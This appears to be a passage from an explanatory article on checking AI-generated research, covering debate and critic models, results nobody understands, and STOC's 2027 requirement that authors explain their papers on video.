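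The first condition is hard to confirm on an open question, since measuring a critic's accuracy requires known answers. Researchers could test the critic on solved problems and assume that its skill carries over to open ones. A debate can't expose a mistake that every participant makes. Such shared mistakes are a particular risk when both debaters are copies of one model.

### Correct results that nobody understands

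A check may show that an answer is right without explaining why. The proof checker Lean accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis even though the proof's human author hadn't mastered large parts of it. Anthropic uses the phrase "alien science" for a possible future in which AI's methods and results become too strange for people to verify. In Anthropic's experiment, its researchers could still follow what the agents had done, and they found most of the ideas simple.

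Theoretical computer scientists have begun to test authors' understanding separately. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in the field, requires a video with every paper submitted for 2027. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, at least one author must appear on screen and explain the result, the ideas behind the proof and the main difficulties, usually in 20 to 30 minutes. AI may help with the slides, but a person has to give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

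STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* explains that AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems "without the need for the authors to understand the problem". Such authors probably couldn't explain their result, say why the problem matters or suggest what to try next, and the conference exists partly so that researchers can learn from one another. The organisers also feared a surge in submissions. The two previous conferences had each received about 800 papers. For 2027 the organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600, even though STOC's *Call for Papers* limits each author to five, and STOC lists 1,665.

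The conference relies on reviewers, not the video, to check whether proofs are correct. A researcher can give a clear talk about a proof with a hidden gap, and someone with a correct machine-made proof may be unable to explain it. Reviewers may use language models to help them. Before the submission deadline for the 2026 conference, STOC also offered authors an optional check of mathematical rigour by a tool based on Google's Gemini. Only the authors and the scheme's organisers saw the results.

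Some scientists may not care whether anyone understands a result, as long as it is right. An engineer can use a theorem without following its proof, and a patient can benefit from a drug whose mechanism is unknown. Understanding matters more when someone wants to extend a result. Computer scientists turned OpenAI's matrix proof into explicit algorithms within weeks because they understood how it worked. Nobody could tell in advance whether the agents' training methods would work on a larger model, so Anthropic had to run the experiment.

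A recorded talk is a fairly weak test of this kind of understanding, because an author can rehearse an explanation that a model wrote. Answers to live questions would be harder to fake. For example, a reviewer could remove one assumption from the theorem and ask the author which step of the proof would fail.
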